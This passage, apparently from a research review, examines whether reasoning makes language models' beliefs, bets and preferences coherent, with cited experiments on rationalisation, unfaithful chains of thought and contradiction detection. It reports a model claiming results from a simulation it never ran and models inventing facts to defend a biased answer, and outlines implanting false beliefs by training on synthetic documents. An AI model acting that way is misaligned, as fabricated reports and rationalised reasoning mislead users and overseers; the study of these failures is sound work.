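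The experiment measured shares of variance, not amounts, so half of the variance could still be a small amount. The strongest models can't have varied very much between runs, because their answers to 16 separate prompts fitted a single number so well. Neither of the two models in the branching test was among the strongest. The test also didn't vary the length of the openings, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would bring the branches together or drive them further apart.

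### Changing a belief on new evidence

Filbry and colleagues did switch reasoning on and off in the same models, but they tested how models update probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem gives the correct update. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a penguin or a camel, and the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes with probability 0.9 for a penguin and 0.3 for a camel. After a yes, the probability that it is a penguin should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

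In one test, models had to identify an invented protein from the results of experiments, using probabilities supplied in the prompt. Without reasoning, their answers were far from correct after only a few experiments, though newer models often picked the right protein as the most likely. With reasoning, their answers were almost exactly right regardless of the number of experiments, and the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

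The other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, comes closer to testing whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other. The researchers had the model judge how likely each answer would be for each animal, combined those judgements using Bayes' theorem, and compared the result with the model's overall judgement of the same animals. Reasoning brought the two much closer together in all three models where it could be switched on and off, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

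Reasoning improves coherence here with the weights held constant, but probably without the model noticing a conflict. A model that reasons can go through the evidence piece by piece and multiply, and its result agrees with the researchers' answer because they calculated theirs the same way. The same explanation worked for gambles.

A method only helps if the model can carry it out. In a harder version of the protein test, the probabilities were impossible to calculate by hand, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation without being told, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the correct Bayesian calculation.

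In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model update on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did, so more coherent updating isn't always better.

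Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with. Suppose the right answer is a penguin, but a model thinks penguins rarely swim. Given evidence that the animal swims, the model would rule out the penguin if it applied Bayes' theorem, but might not if it used a less rigorous method. Egan similarly argued that people's inconsistent beliefs can fit the evidence better than consistent ones would. Longer reasoning that made every judgement follow from the others could therefore spread a mistake instead of correcting it.

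### Saying one thing and doing another

A model's stated probabilities can satisfy the laws of probability and still have little to do with its actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them $100 to bet on the same events at the odds from a forecasting site. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on Yes if the site's odds imply 45%.

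The models often bet against their own forecasts. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side it had said was underpriced, and under some conditions the GPT models bet against their forecasts in most cases. Yet GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet the ideal amount every time on a fair coin with lopsided odds, so they were able to work out a good bet. The bets were also consistent with each other, as about 90% of a model's bets stayed on the same side when the instructions about risk changed.

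One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model did different amounts of reasoning for the bet and the forecast. In one version, the model had to give its forecast as a single letter, T or F, and the researchers read its confidence from the probability of that letter. For the bet, they allowed the model to reason, told it to form its own estimate first, and showed it the market's estimate. Given the branching test, the instance that placed the bet could plausibly have had a different belief by then. This can't fully explain the mismatch, because it also appeared when the model wrote out an analysis before giving its forecast.

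Seeing the market price doesn't justify the bets either. Someone who estimates a 70% chance and learns that the market price implies 45% might reasonably lower their estimate to 55%, but would still bet on Yes.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to test whether they backed down more readily when less confident. On a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger of the two and the one trained to reason, scored 0.44. Telling three small open-weight models to answer without extended step-by-step reasoning raised their consistency by an average of 0.02 on one measure and 0.10 on another. But the change ranged from −0.45 to +0.86 depending on the model and questions, so the averages are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps or hurts.

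*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap when models can decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative enough for them to follow a rule like this, but they mostly kept answering when the penalties were high and lost many points.

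Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to make. If a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and those it diagnoses have the disease more often than those it doesn't, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

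They ran GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning on four tasks, using 200 patients for each. The first two columns of numbers show how much information about the illness was left over in the decision, where zero is ideal. The last two show how much knowing the decision improved a statistical prediction of the illness:

| Task | Left over, minimal reasoning | Left over, high reasoning | Improvement, minimal | Improvement, high |
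|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 | 0.075 | 18.4% | 9.9% |
| Crying infants | 0.223 | 0.190 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Fever in children | 0.145 | 0.094 | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

For heart disease, more reasoning roughly halved the gap between GPT-5's stated probabilities and its decisions on both measures. For crying and fever, it reduced the leftover information, but knowing the decision improved the prediction slightly more than it did with less reasoning. For diabetes, both measures got slightly worse. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the increase in how much the decision improved the fever prediction is not. Overall, this is weak evidence that reasoning makes GPT-5's stated probabilities and decisions agree more.

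Yamin and colleagues describe a model with leftover information as knowing more than it says. There may be a duller explanation. If each conversation produces a slightly different belief, as in the branching test, then the decision is a second reading of the patient, and two noisy readings predict an illness better than one. A perfectly candid model would fail the test for that reason alone. Asking for the probability many times and using the average would help to separate the two explanations. Smolin and Wilder did something like this when they inferred a belief from all 16 answers, and in their strongest models the decisions contained little further information. (The 16 answers included the decision itself, which made this easier.)

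Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities agreed with one another. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. No model was consistently best at this, and the models whose decisions matched their probabilities weren't necessarily the ones whose probabilities agreed with one another. A reasoning method that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

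### Preferences that go in circles

A model's choices can also conflict with one another when no probabilities are involved. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, and will end up with B again and less money. Coherent preferences are transitive, so they never form a cycle like this.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in the choices of 20 models. They offered each model two tasks at a time and had it start on the one it chose. The tasks were questions, mostly from Quora, in one experiment and professional work in another. In the question experiment, cycles were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67).

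Position bias accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the two tasks in each pair, so a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing at random. Three tasks make three pairs, with eight possible sets of choices, two of which are cycles. Such a model would therefore show cyclic preferences a quarter of the time, even though it doesn't prefer any task to another.

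When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60. On professional work it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They still prefer the result with all the models included, arguing that a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair if the concern is that someone could exploit the model. But a model that just picks the first option has no conflicting preferences to reconcile, so removing that bias wouldn't show that it had resolved a conflict.

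Cycles can also come from weak preferences. A model that barely prefers one task to another will choose differently from run to run, and some of those choices will form cycles by chance. More capable models had stronger preferences on average, which by itself would produce fewer cycles.

Reasoning is hard to separate from capability here too. The six least capable models all ran without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could choose to. Tak and colleagues compared reasoning more directly and found that models with thinking enabled satisfied transitivity and the other axioms more often. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only without reasoning. They could also make a direct comparison by running it in both modes on the same pairs, with enough repeats to distinguish cyclic preferences from choices that vary between repeats.

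## Reasoning that defends the first answer

A longer chain of thought can also leave a contradiction unresolved while making both sides more convincing. If a model would answer Yes to both a question and its reverse however long it reasoned, the extra reasoning only adds better arguments for each answer.

### Rationalisation and honest confirmation

Rationalisation is reasoning that supports an answer already fixed by something the reasoning doesn't mention. People often guess an answer and then check it, which is honest as long as the check could have changed their answer. A rationaliser would have kept the same answer even if the facts had pointed elsewhere, and found other reasons for it.

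A single trace is often not enough to distinguish honest reasoning from rationalisation. Suppose two models are asked whether one book is longer than another. Both give 800 pages for the first and 700 for the second, and both answer Yes. Their traces could be identical. If the question is reversed, the honest model will give the same page counts and answer No, but the rationalising model will come up with page counts that allow another Yes.

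Knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is faithful either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experts' judgements of the faithfulness of 1,183 traces from four models. Of the 790 correct answers, 185 (23%) came with unfaithful reasoning, and of the 393 wrong answers, 189 (48%) came with faithful reasoning. The experts classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as arguments for a predetermined answer. Most of the others had breaks in the logic, such as skipped steps. But the experts could judge only from the text, so they could have missed a well-written rationalisation.

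### Reversed comparison questions

The Ajay River question comes from a test that compares answers instead of judging traces one at a time. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions on topics such as book lengths, film release dates and the locations of US counties. They chose fairly obscure items to make the questions hard, and had a model discard pairs in which the same answer to both questions might not be a contradiction. One of the researchers then checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and found about 2% ambiguous.

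They ran each question ten times on 15 leading models from 2024 and 2025, counting different thinking settings as separate models, and on one model trained only to predict text. They flagged a pair if it met three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word.
2. Across all the questions about that property and comparison, the model's answers leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
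3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Suppose a model is asked two questions ten times each. It answers Yes nine times when the correct answer is Yes, and seven times when the correct answer is No. Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 30% on the second, and 16 of its 20 answers are Yes. The pair counts if the model also leans towards Yes on that type of question in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the river and the salt flat easily meet the first criterion, with 99% accuracy on one question and at most 37% on the other.

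A model that answered each question by coin toss would contradict itself in half of all pairings, but the test would rarely flag it because its accuracy would be about the same on both questions. The rates below therefore measure only one kind of inconsistency, a repeatable preference for one word.

| Model | Trained reasoning | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
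| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | No | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token budget | Yes | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token budget | Yes | 0.04% |

Chance doesn't explain most of these cases. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

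Every model was prompted to think step by step, so the table compares ordinary step-by-step answers with trained reasoning and doesn't show whether either is better than answering immediately. Trained reasoning looks better than ordinary steps, most clearly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where turning on thinking cut the rate from 1.84% to 0.04%. But GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did as well as DeepSeek R1.

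### Altered facts and switched arguments

In the flagged pairs, the facts a model cited often changed with the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered Yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and also when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages for both questions. But it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten runs on the first question, and about 600 pages in all ten runs on the second.

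In the other main pattern, the model switched arguments between the two questions, as in the river and salt-flat case, where Gemini 2.5 Flash used latitude to answer only one of them. DeepSeek R1 did something similar with Carson City, Nevada, and Cape May County, New Jersey. When asked whether the county was further north, it compared the city with the county's main latitude, but when asked whether the city was further north, it used the county's northernmost point. It mostly answered No to both questions.

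Arcuschin and colleagues had a model sort the flagged pairs by pattern. In the median model, 52% of the pairs involved altered facts but no switch of argument. Another 45% involved a switch of argument, including 18% in which the facts stayed the same.

In some flagged pairs, the model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out which of two places in Syria was further south, then gave the opposite answer. This isn't rationalisation, because the reasoning supports the answer the model didn't give.

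With thinking off, such slips appeared in 94% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flagged pairs, whereas altered facts appeared in only 14%. Multiplying the altered-fact shares by the overall rates gives a rough estimate of how often Claude altered facts across all pairs: 0.26% with thinking off, 0.04% with the small thinking budget, and 0.19% with the large one. These percentages represent about a dozen pairs at most, but they suggest that Claude improved with thinking mainly because it stopped getting the final answer wrong. With the large budget, it changed its facts to suit the question almost as often as it did without thinking.

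### What the larger budget added

Increasing Claude's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens raised the number of flagged pairs from 2 to about 12. Arcuschin and colleagues read the traces and found that, on some questions, the model had declined to answer for lack of information in the shorter runs but had made up grounds for a Yes or a No in the longer ones. The share of questions on which at least one of the ten runs ended without a clear answer fell from 27.1% with the small budget to 6.5% with the large one. About 80% of the pairs flagged at the large budget included a question that the model had sometimes declined to answer at the small one.

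The small budget's near-perfect score therefore comes partly from Claude responding that it didn't know. This is a sensible way to avoid contradiction, but it doesn't settle which answer is true. It also doesn't help every model. When the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 2.17% to 1.03%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49% to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with thinking off rose slightly.

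A question about two Indian films shows how a model can make up grounds for its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could date *Taal* to 1999 but could not date *Puratchikkaaran*. Asked for that date five times with thinking off, it replied each time that it had no specific information. With thinking on, it gave 2008, 1987, 1987, 2008–2009 and 2013. It then answered Yes in 25 of 25 runs when asked whether *Taal* was the later film, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was. About a third of the traces included doubt about the date, but none of the final responses did.

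Across all the models, response length had essentially no correlation with whether the response's pair was flagged (r = 0.009), though the correlation within individual models ranged from −0.05 to 0.31. The responses were mostly short, at about 1,500 characters, so these correlations are weak evidence about traces of tens of thousands of tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues connect the budget result with evidence from Gema and colleagues that irrelevant information can distract a model in a long trace.

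### Motivated reasoning or uneven recall?

These patterns could also arise without rationalisation if the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. In that case, Claude would have recalled a different date each time and reasoned from it to an answer, rather than settling on Yes first and then looking for a date to fit.

The wording did influence the dates in the film example. Any date other than 1999 makes Yes correct for exactly one of the two questions. If Claude had drawn its dates the same way for both, its rates of answering Yes should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 192%. This influence is compatible with either explanation, because asking whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* hints that *Puratchikkaaran* is older, and the hint alone could lead Claude to recall an earlier date.

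Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the changes are too systematic for this explanation. Models often keep the correct facts for one question and alter them for the other to suit their usual answer. But the third criterion selects pairs in which the mistakes follow the model's lean, so the flagged pairs are partly guaranteed to show this pattern. A better reply is that hints in the wording should always push models towards Yes, but on some topics, including the river and the salt flat, they lean towards No.

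They also point out that in 18% of pairs the argument changed but the facts didn't, which different recall of facts can't explain. However, the wording of a question could prompt the model to recall a different argument, just as it could a different fact.

For their last piece of evidence, Arcuschin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B just before it began to reason. They used the probe to predict how often the model would answer Yes to a given type of question. On topics the probe hadn't been trained on, it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in that rate. The model's lean toward Yes or No therefore exists before the first word of reasoning. This doesn't prove that the lean causes the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation.

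### Changing the answer before the reasoning starts

To test for causation, researchers can alter a model's internal state and see whether its answer and reasoning change. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models that weren't trained to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic puzzles, social behaviour and sport. The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before the reasoning began and calculated

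*w* = average state before a Yes − average state before a No

They then measured how closely the state for a new question pointed in the direction *w*. On most combinations of model and task, this measure had a more than 90% chance of ranking a question that would end in Yes above one that would end in No, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were worst on the logic puzzles, at 69–88%. Step-by-step reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on those puzzles, so the models were probably still computing those answers as they wrote.

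Next, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the model's internal state while it wrote, to push it towards Yes, or subtracted it, to push towards No. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning changed too. In one case, a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to support the answer it was being pushed towards. In another, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

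The Messi case looks like rationalisation, since the false fact came after the push. But the researchers kept pushing up to the final answer, so in the limes case they may simply have forced that answer. The pushes also damaged the reasoning more generally. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, 108 came with reasoning that was both false and illogical, compared with 47 in which false premises logically supported the conclusion.

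Two simpler interventions suggest that the answer a model has before it reasons usually isn't final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a similar passage that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

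The results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its early state predicted its answer less well on every task except anachronisms, and pushing that state along *w* had almost no effect, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues speculate that training makes such a model depend more on what it writes. Alternatively, their method may be a poor way to steer this kind of model.

### Early answers in reasoning models

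Larger reasoning models sometimes have an answer long before they write it down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on general-knowledge exam questions and much harder graduate-level science questions. At various points in each trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal state. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the reasoning written so far had reached an answer.

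On the general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, while the text still read as if the model were undecided. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On the science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model wrote, and stopping early saved only 30%.

Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative. It misrepresents when the model reached its answer, but it need not be rationalisation. A model that recalls the capital of France has no hidden bias to defend and would probably also answer the reversed question correctly.

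Some of the apparent hesitation was genuine. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the predicted answer. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same moment, so the link is better supported for whole responses than for individual uses of "wait".

Reasoning also frequently replaces the first answer with a better one. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models the same kind of truncation test that Pan and colleagues used. On the same graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Between 7% and 11% of the answers went from right to wrong, but more went from wrong to right. Traces from other questions, cut to the same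 length, didn't help, so most of the gain came from the content of the reasoning.

However, the models became more confident as they reasoned, whether they were right or wrong. Someone who saw only the final confidence would struggle to tell a corrected answer from a well-defended mistake.

### How strongly the model holds its first answer

Whether a first answer survives may depend on how confident the model was in it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. To measure a model's initial belief, they recorded the probability *pᵢ* it gave to each of *n* options before reasoning, and calculated

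entropy = −(1/ln *n*) × Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Normalized entropy is 1 when the model gives every option the same probability and 0 when it gives one option a probability of 100%. A model that gives 96% to one of five options and 1% to each of the others has a normalized entropy of about 0.14.

In their main example, where Mistral-7B answered common-sense questions, lower entropy correlated with shorter reasoning. This reasoning also included more support for the chosen answer and less explanation of why the alternatives were wrong, and it was more likely to end with the model's original answer. Easy questions could produce all of these correlations, since there is little to say about an option that is obviously wrong.

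Wan and colleagues then had one model answer using reasoning that another had written. They kept only questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the reader's own first choice and contained enough information to reach it. The table shows how often the reader adopted the answer that the reasoning supported:

| Reader and writer | Questions | Strong first belief | Medium | Weak |
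|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B reads Mistral-7B | Common sense | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-7B reads OLMo2-7B | Common sense | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| OLMo2-7B reads Mistral-7B | Social situations | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B reads OLMo2-7B | Social situations | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

A strong first belief made the readers harder to persuade, but that isn't necessarily a bias. Readers with good reason to be confident should change their minds less often, and some of the borrowed reasoning was presumably wrong. To test for bias, an experimenter would have to compare how often the readers rejected correct reasoning with how often they rejected incorrect reasoning.

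If the pattern carries over to larger models, conflicting answers would be hardest to reconcile in the cases that matter most, where the model is confident in a different answer under each framing of the question. It will tend to argue for whichever answer comes up first, whereas it can easily give up one of two answers if it is unsure about both.

### When the reasoning disagrees with the first guess

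In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more when their reasoning led away from their first guess. They made each model answer immediately, 64 times per question, and compared those guesses with the answer it reached after reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models, the reasoning traces were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses differed more from the final answer.

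DeepSeek-R1, for example, first guessed that "strawberry" contains two *r*'s. It then spelled out the word, correctly counted three, and kept rechecking. Harder questions can't easily explain the general pattern, because the models took about as long in each group to reach their first worked-out answer, and the extra text came after it.

Dang and colleagues tested the cause in two ways, both with a 14-billion-parameter model. First, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer. This cut the reasoning that followed by 31–53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They had noticed that the model attended much more to the question just before it began to recheck, and they think that rereading the question revives the guess. But deleting the question also stops the model from checking whether it read the question correctly, so the guess may not cause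 all of the extra reasoning.

The other test changed the guess itself. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about how many times a character appears in a word, and then asked it to count. They compared the results with training on statements about other words:

| Statement in training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, about another word | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Wrong, about the word in question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
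| Correct, about another word | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Correct, about the word in question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A wrong guess made the reasoning 28% longer, and a correct one made it 31% shorter. (The first two rows used words on which the model's guesses were already good, and the last two used words on which they were bad.)

When its count disagrees with its guess, the model checks again, although the trace may never mention the guess. This is the closest these experiments come to a model detecting a conflict between two of its own answers. The model usually settles on the count. DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers were right on 55.8% of the Chinese-language counting questions, and its reasoned answers on 99.2%. Still, planting a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 6 points, so the model sometimes accepts a guess over a count it could have done correctly.

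Counting letters is a favourable case for reasoning because the word is in the prompt and the model can check it repeatedly. The release date of *Puratchikkaaran* wasn't in the prompt, and Claude had no reliable memory of it, so its reasoning could not test whichever answer the question suggested.

### How people explain their choices

Psychologists have found something similar in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. A model does much the same when it leans towards Yes on questions about films and justifies each Yes with a date.

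Unlike the shoppers, who explained a choice they had already made, a model writes its reasoning before it gives its answer. That reasoning can still change the answer, as Cox and colleagues found when they substituted a misleading passage.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They say people are good at finding support for their own side, and much better at spotting weaknesses in someone else's argument than in their own. They conclude that reasoning works best when people who disagree reason together, and that a person reasoning alone tends to become more convinced of what they already thought.

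Models show a similar difference between producing arguments and judging them. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, a university competition problem that asks for which whole numbers *n* an equation has solutions. Claude tried one example with *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but Claude had not done any such examination. When the researchers showed Claude the step in a new conversation and asked whether it contained an obviously invalid deduction, Claude said yes. However, they had not asked Claude to look for flaws in the first prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

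## Finding contradictions when told to look for them

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could spot the flaw in its own proof when asked about it, so a model might also find the contradictions among its beliefs if told to look for them.

Whether a model finds a contradiction depends partly on where the contradiction is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between passages in the prompt, conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training, and conflicts within what it learned. If both statements are in the prompt, the model only has to detect that they conflict. For the two answers about the Ajay River, it would first have to retrieve one of them.

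### Contradictions in the prompt

*LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on sets of two to five statements. To build the sets, a program starts with a proposition *p*, adds related formulas such as "not *p*", "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*", and keeps expanding these in the same way while recording how they are related. It then picks formulas that are no more than six steps apart, works out which combinations of truth values are possible, and translates the formulas into English using randomly chosen words.

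Suppose the statements are "The lamp is old" and "The lamp is old and the door is green". There are four ways to label them true or false, and the only contradictory one labels the first false and the second true. Five statements have 32 possible labellings.

In the simpler task, the models saw one labelling and had to decide whether it led to a contradiction. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples:

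| Model | Consistent, 2 statements | Consistent, 5 statements | Contradictory, 2 statements | Contradictory, 5 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.3% | 74.9% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 78.4% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 84.5% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 34.1% | 86.1% | 93.8% |

As the sets of statements grew, these models got slightly better at recognising contradictory labellings but much worse at recognising consistent ones, so their overall accuracy fell. With five statements, Claude Sonnet 4 got 66% of the consistent cases wrong, presumably by reporting contradictions in them. A model that checked its own beliefs this way would report many conflicts that didn't exist.

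The harder task was to list every consistent labelling. Without worked examples, GPT-5 gave a completely correct list for 38% of the two-statement sets, 44% of the three-statement sets, 25% of the four-statement sets and 7% of the five-statement sets. Its average rose to 34%, the best result of any model, when the prompt included three examples with their reasoning.

Much of this difficulty comes from having more chances to make a mistake. A model that judges each labelling correctly 90% of the time would get all 8 labellings of three statements right 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and all 16 labellings of four statements right 19% of the time. GPT-5 did about this well or better on both. Its result for two statements is unusual, since the same calculation predicts 66%.

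The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the best at the simpler task. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored about 50% on two statements, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 59% to 85% when the prompt included three examples, so it may have misunderstood the task without them. *LogiConBench* doesn't compare any model with its reasoning on and off, so its results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

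*SATBench* (2025) uses puzzles based on the satisfiability problem. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65.0% on the hard puzzles with no solution, compared with 50% for guessing. To be sure that a puzzle has no solution, a model must rule out every combination of true and false values, which takes far more work than checking one labelling of five statements.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But this skill may not help a model find contradictions among its own beliefs. When Chen et al. replaced the random statements with common-sense facts or obvious falsehoods, performance hardly changed, because the models translated the sentences into symbols and worked on those. They could do the task without using their beliefs about the world.

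### Following a belief through a logic problem

In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to determine when a model settles on its answer to a logic problem, which its score doesn't show. They cut the reasoning short and asked the model how confident it was in an answer. They wanted to separate the parts of the reasoning that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible.

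Such changes are hard to measure. Preliminary experiments in *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought* couldn't detect belief updating in older models without reasoning training. Interrupting a model with a new question may also lead it to work out more of the problem in order to answer. *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought* avoids interrupting the model by using probes, as Boppana and colleagues did.

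A model may also look consistent on logic problems with known answers just because it is good at solving them. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, therefore examined whether a model's beliefs before and after its context was extended fit together. Size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

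### A document that contradicts what the model knows

When a document contradicts something a model learned in training, the model reads one side of the conflict and has to recall the other. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on such conflicts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers selected 86 exam questions on health, economics and psychology that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated a document supporting a wrong answer to each.

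In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older collections of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. On all but one of the collections, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time. Nobody had told them to check the document, so the test measures how often they notice a conflict unprompted.

The models missed plausible documents most often. In realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues, in which plausible contradictory text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge.

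Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Noticing the conflict may have helped, but when a document is implausible, the conflict is easier to notice and the document's answer is easier to reject, so implausibility could explain both the flagging and the correct answers. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway.

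Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in its answers. Checking only the reasoning would therefore undercount how often Claude detected the conflict, and checking only the answers would undercount detection by the other three models.

### False facts implanted in training

Both sides of a conflict can also come from training. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* asks models logically related questions separately, and finds that a model may accept "if A then B" while denying "if not B then not A". GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the 18 models tested, even though it isn't a reasoning model and the others included o3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2. But the models weren't told to look for conflicts with their other answers.

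In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs that they could track in a model, then told it to look for contradictions. For each false fact, they started with a description of a world in which it was true, including background, explanations and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained the target model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

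To test the effect of reasoning, they implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B. Two of the facts contradicted basic knowledge, two were subtle technical falsehoods, and two were false but conceivable accounts of recent events. The researchers then asked open-ended questions about each and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
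- They told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
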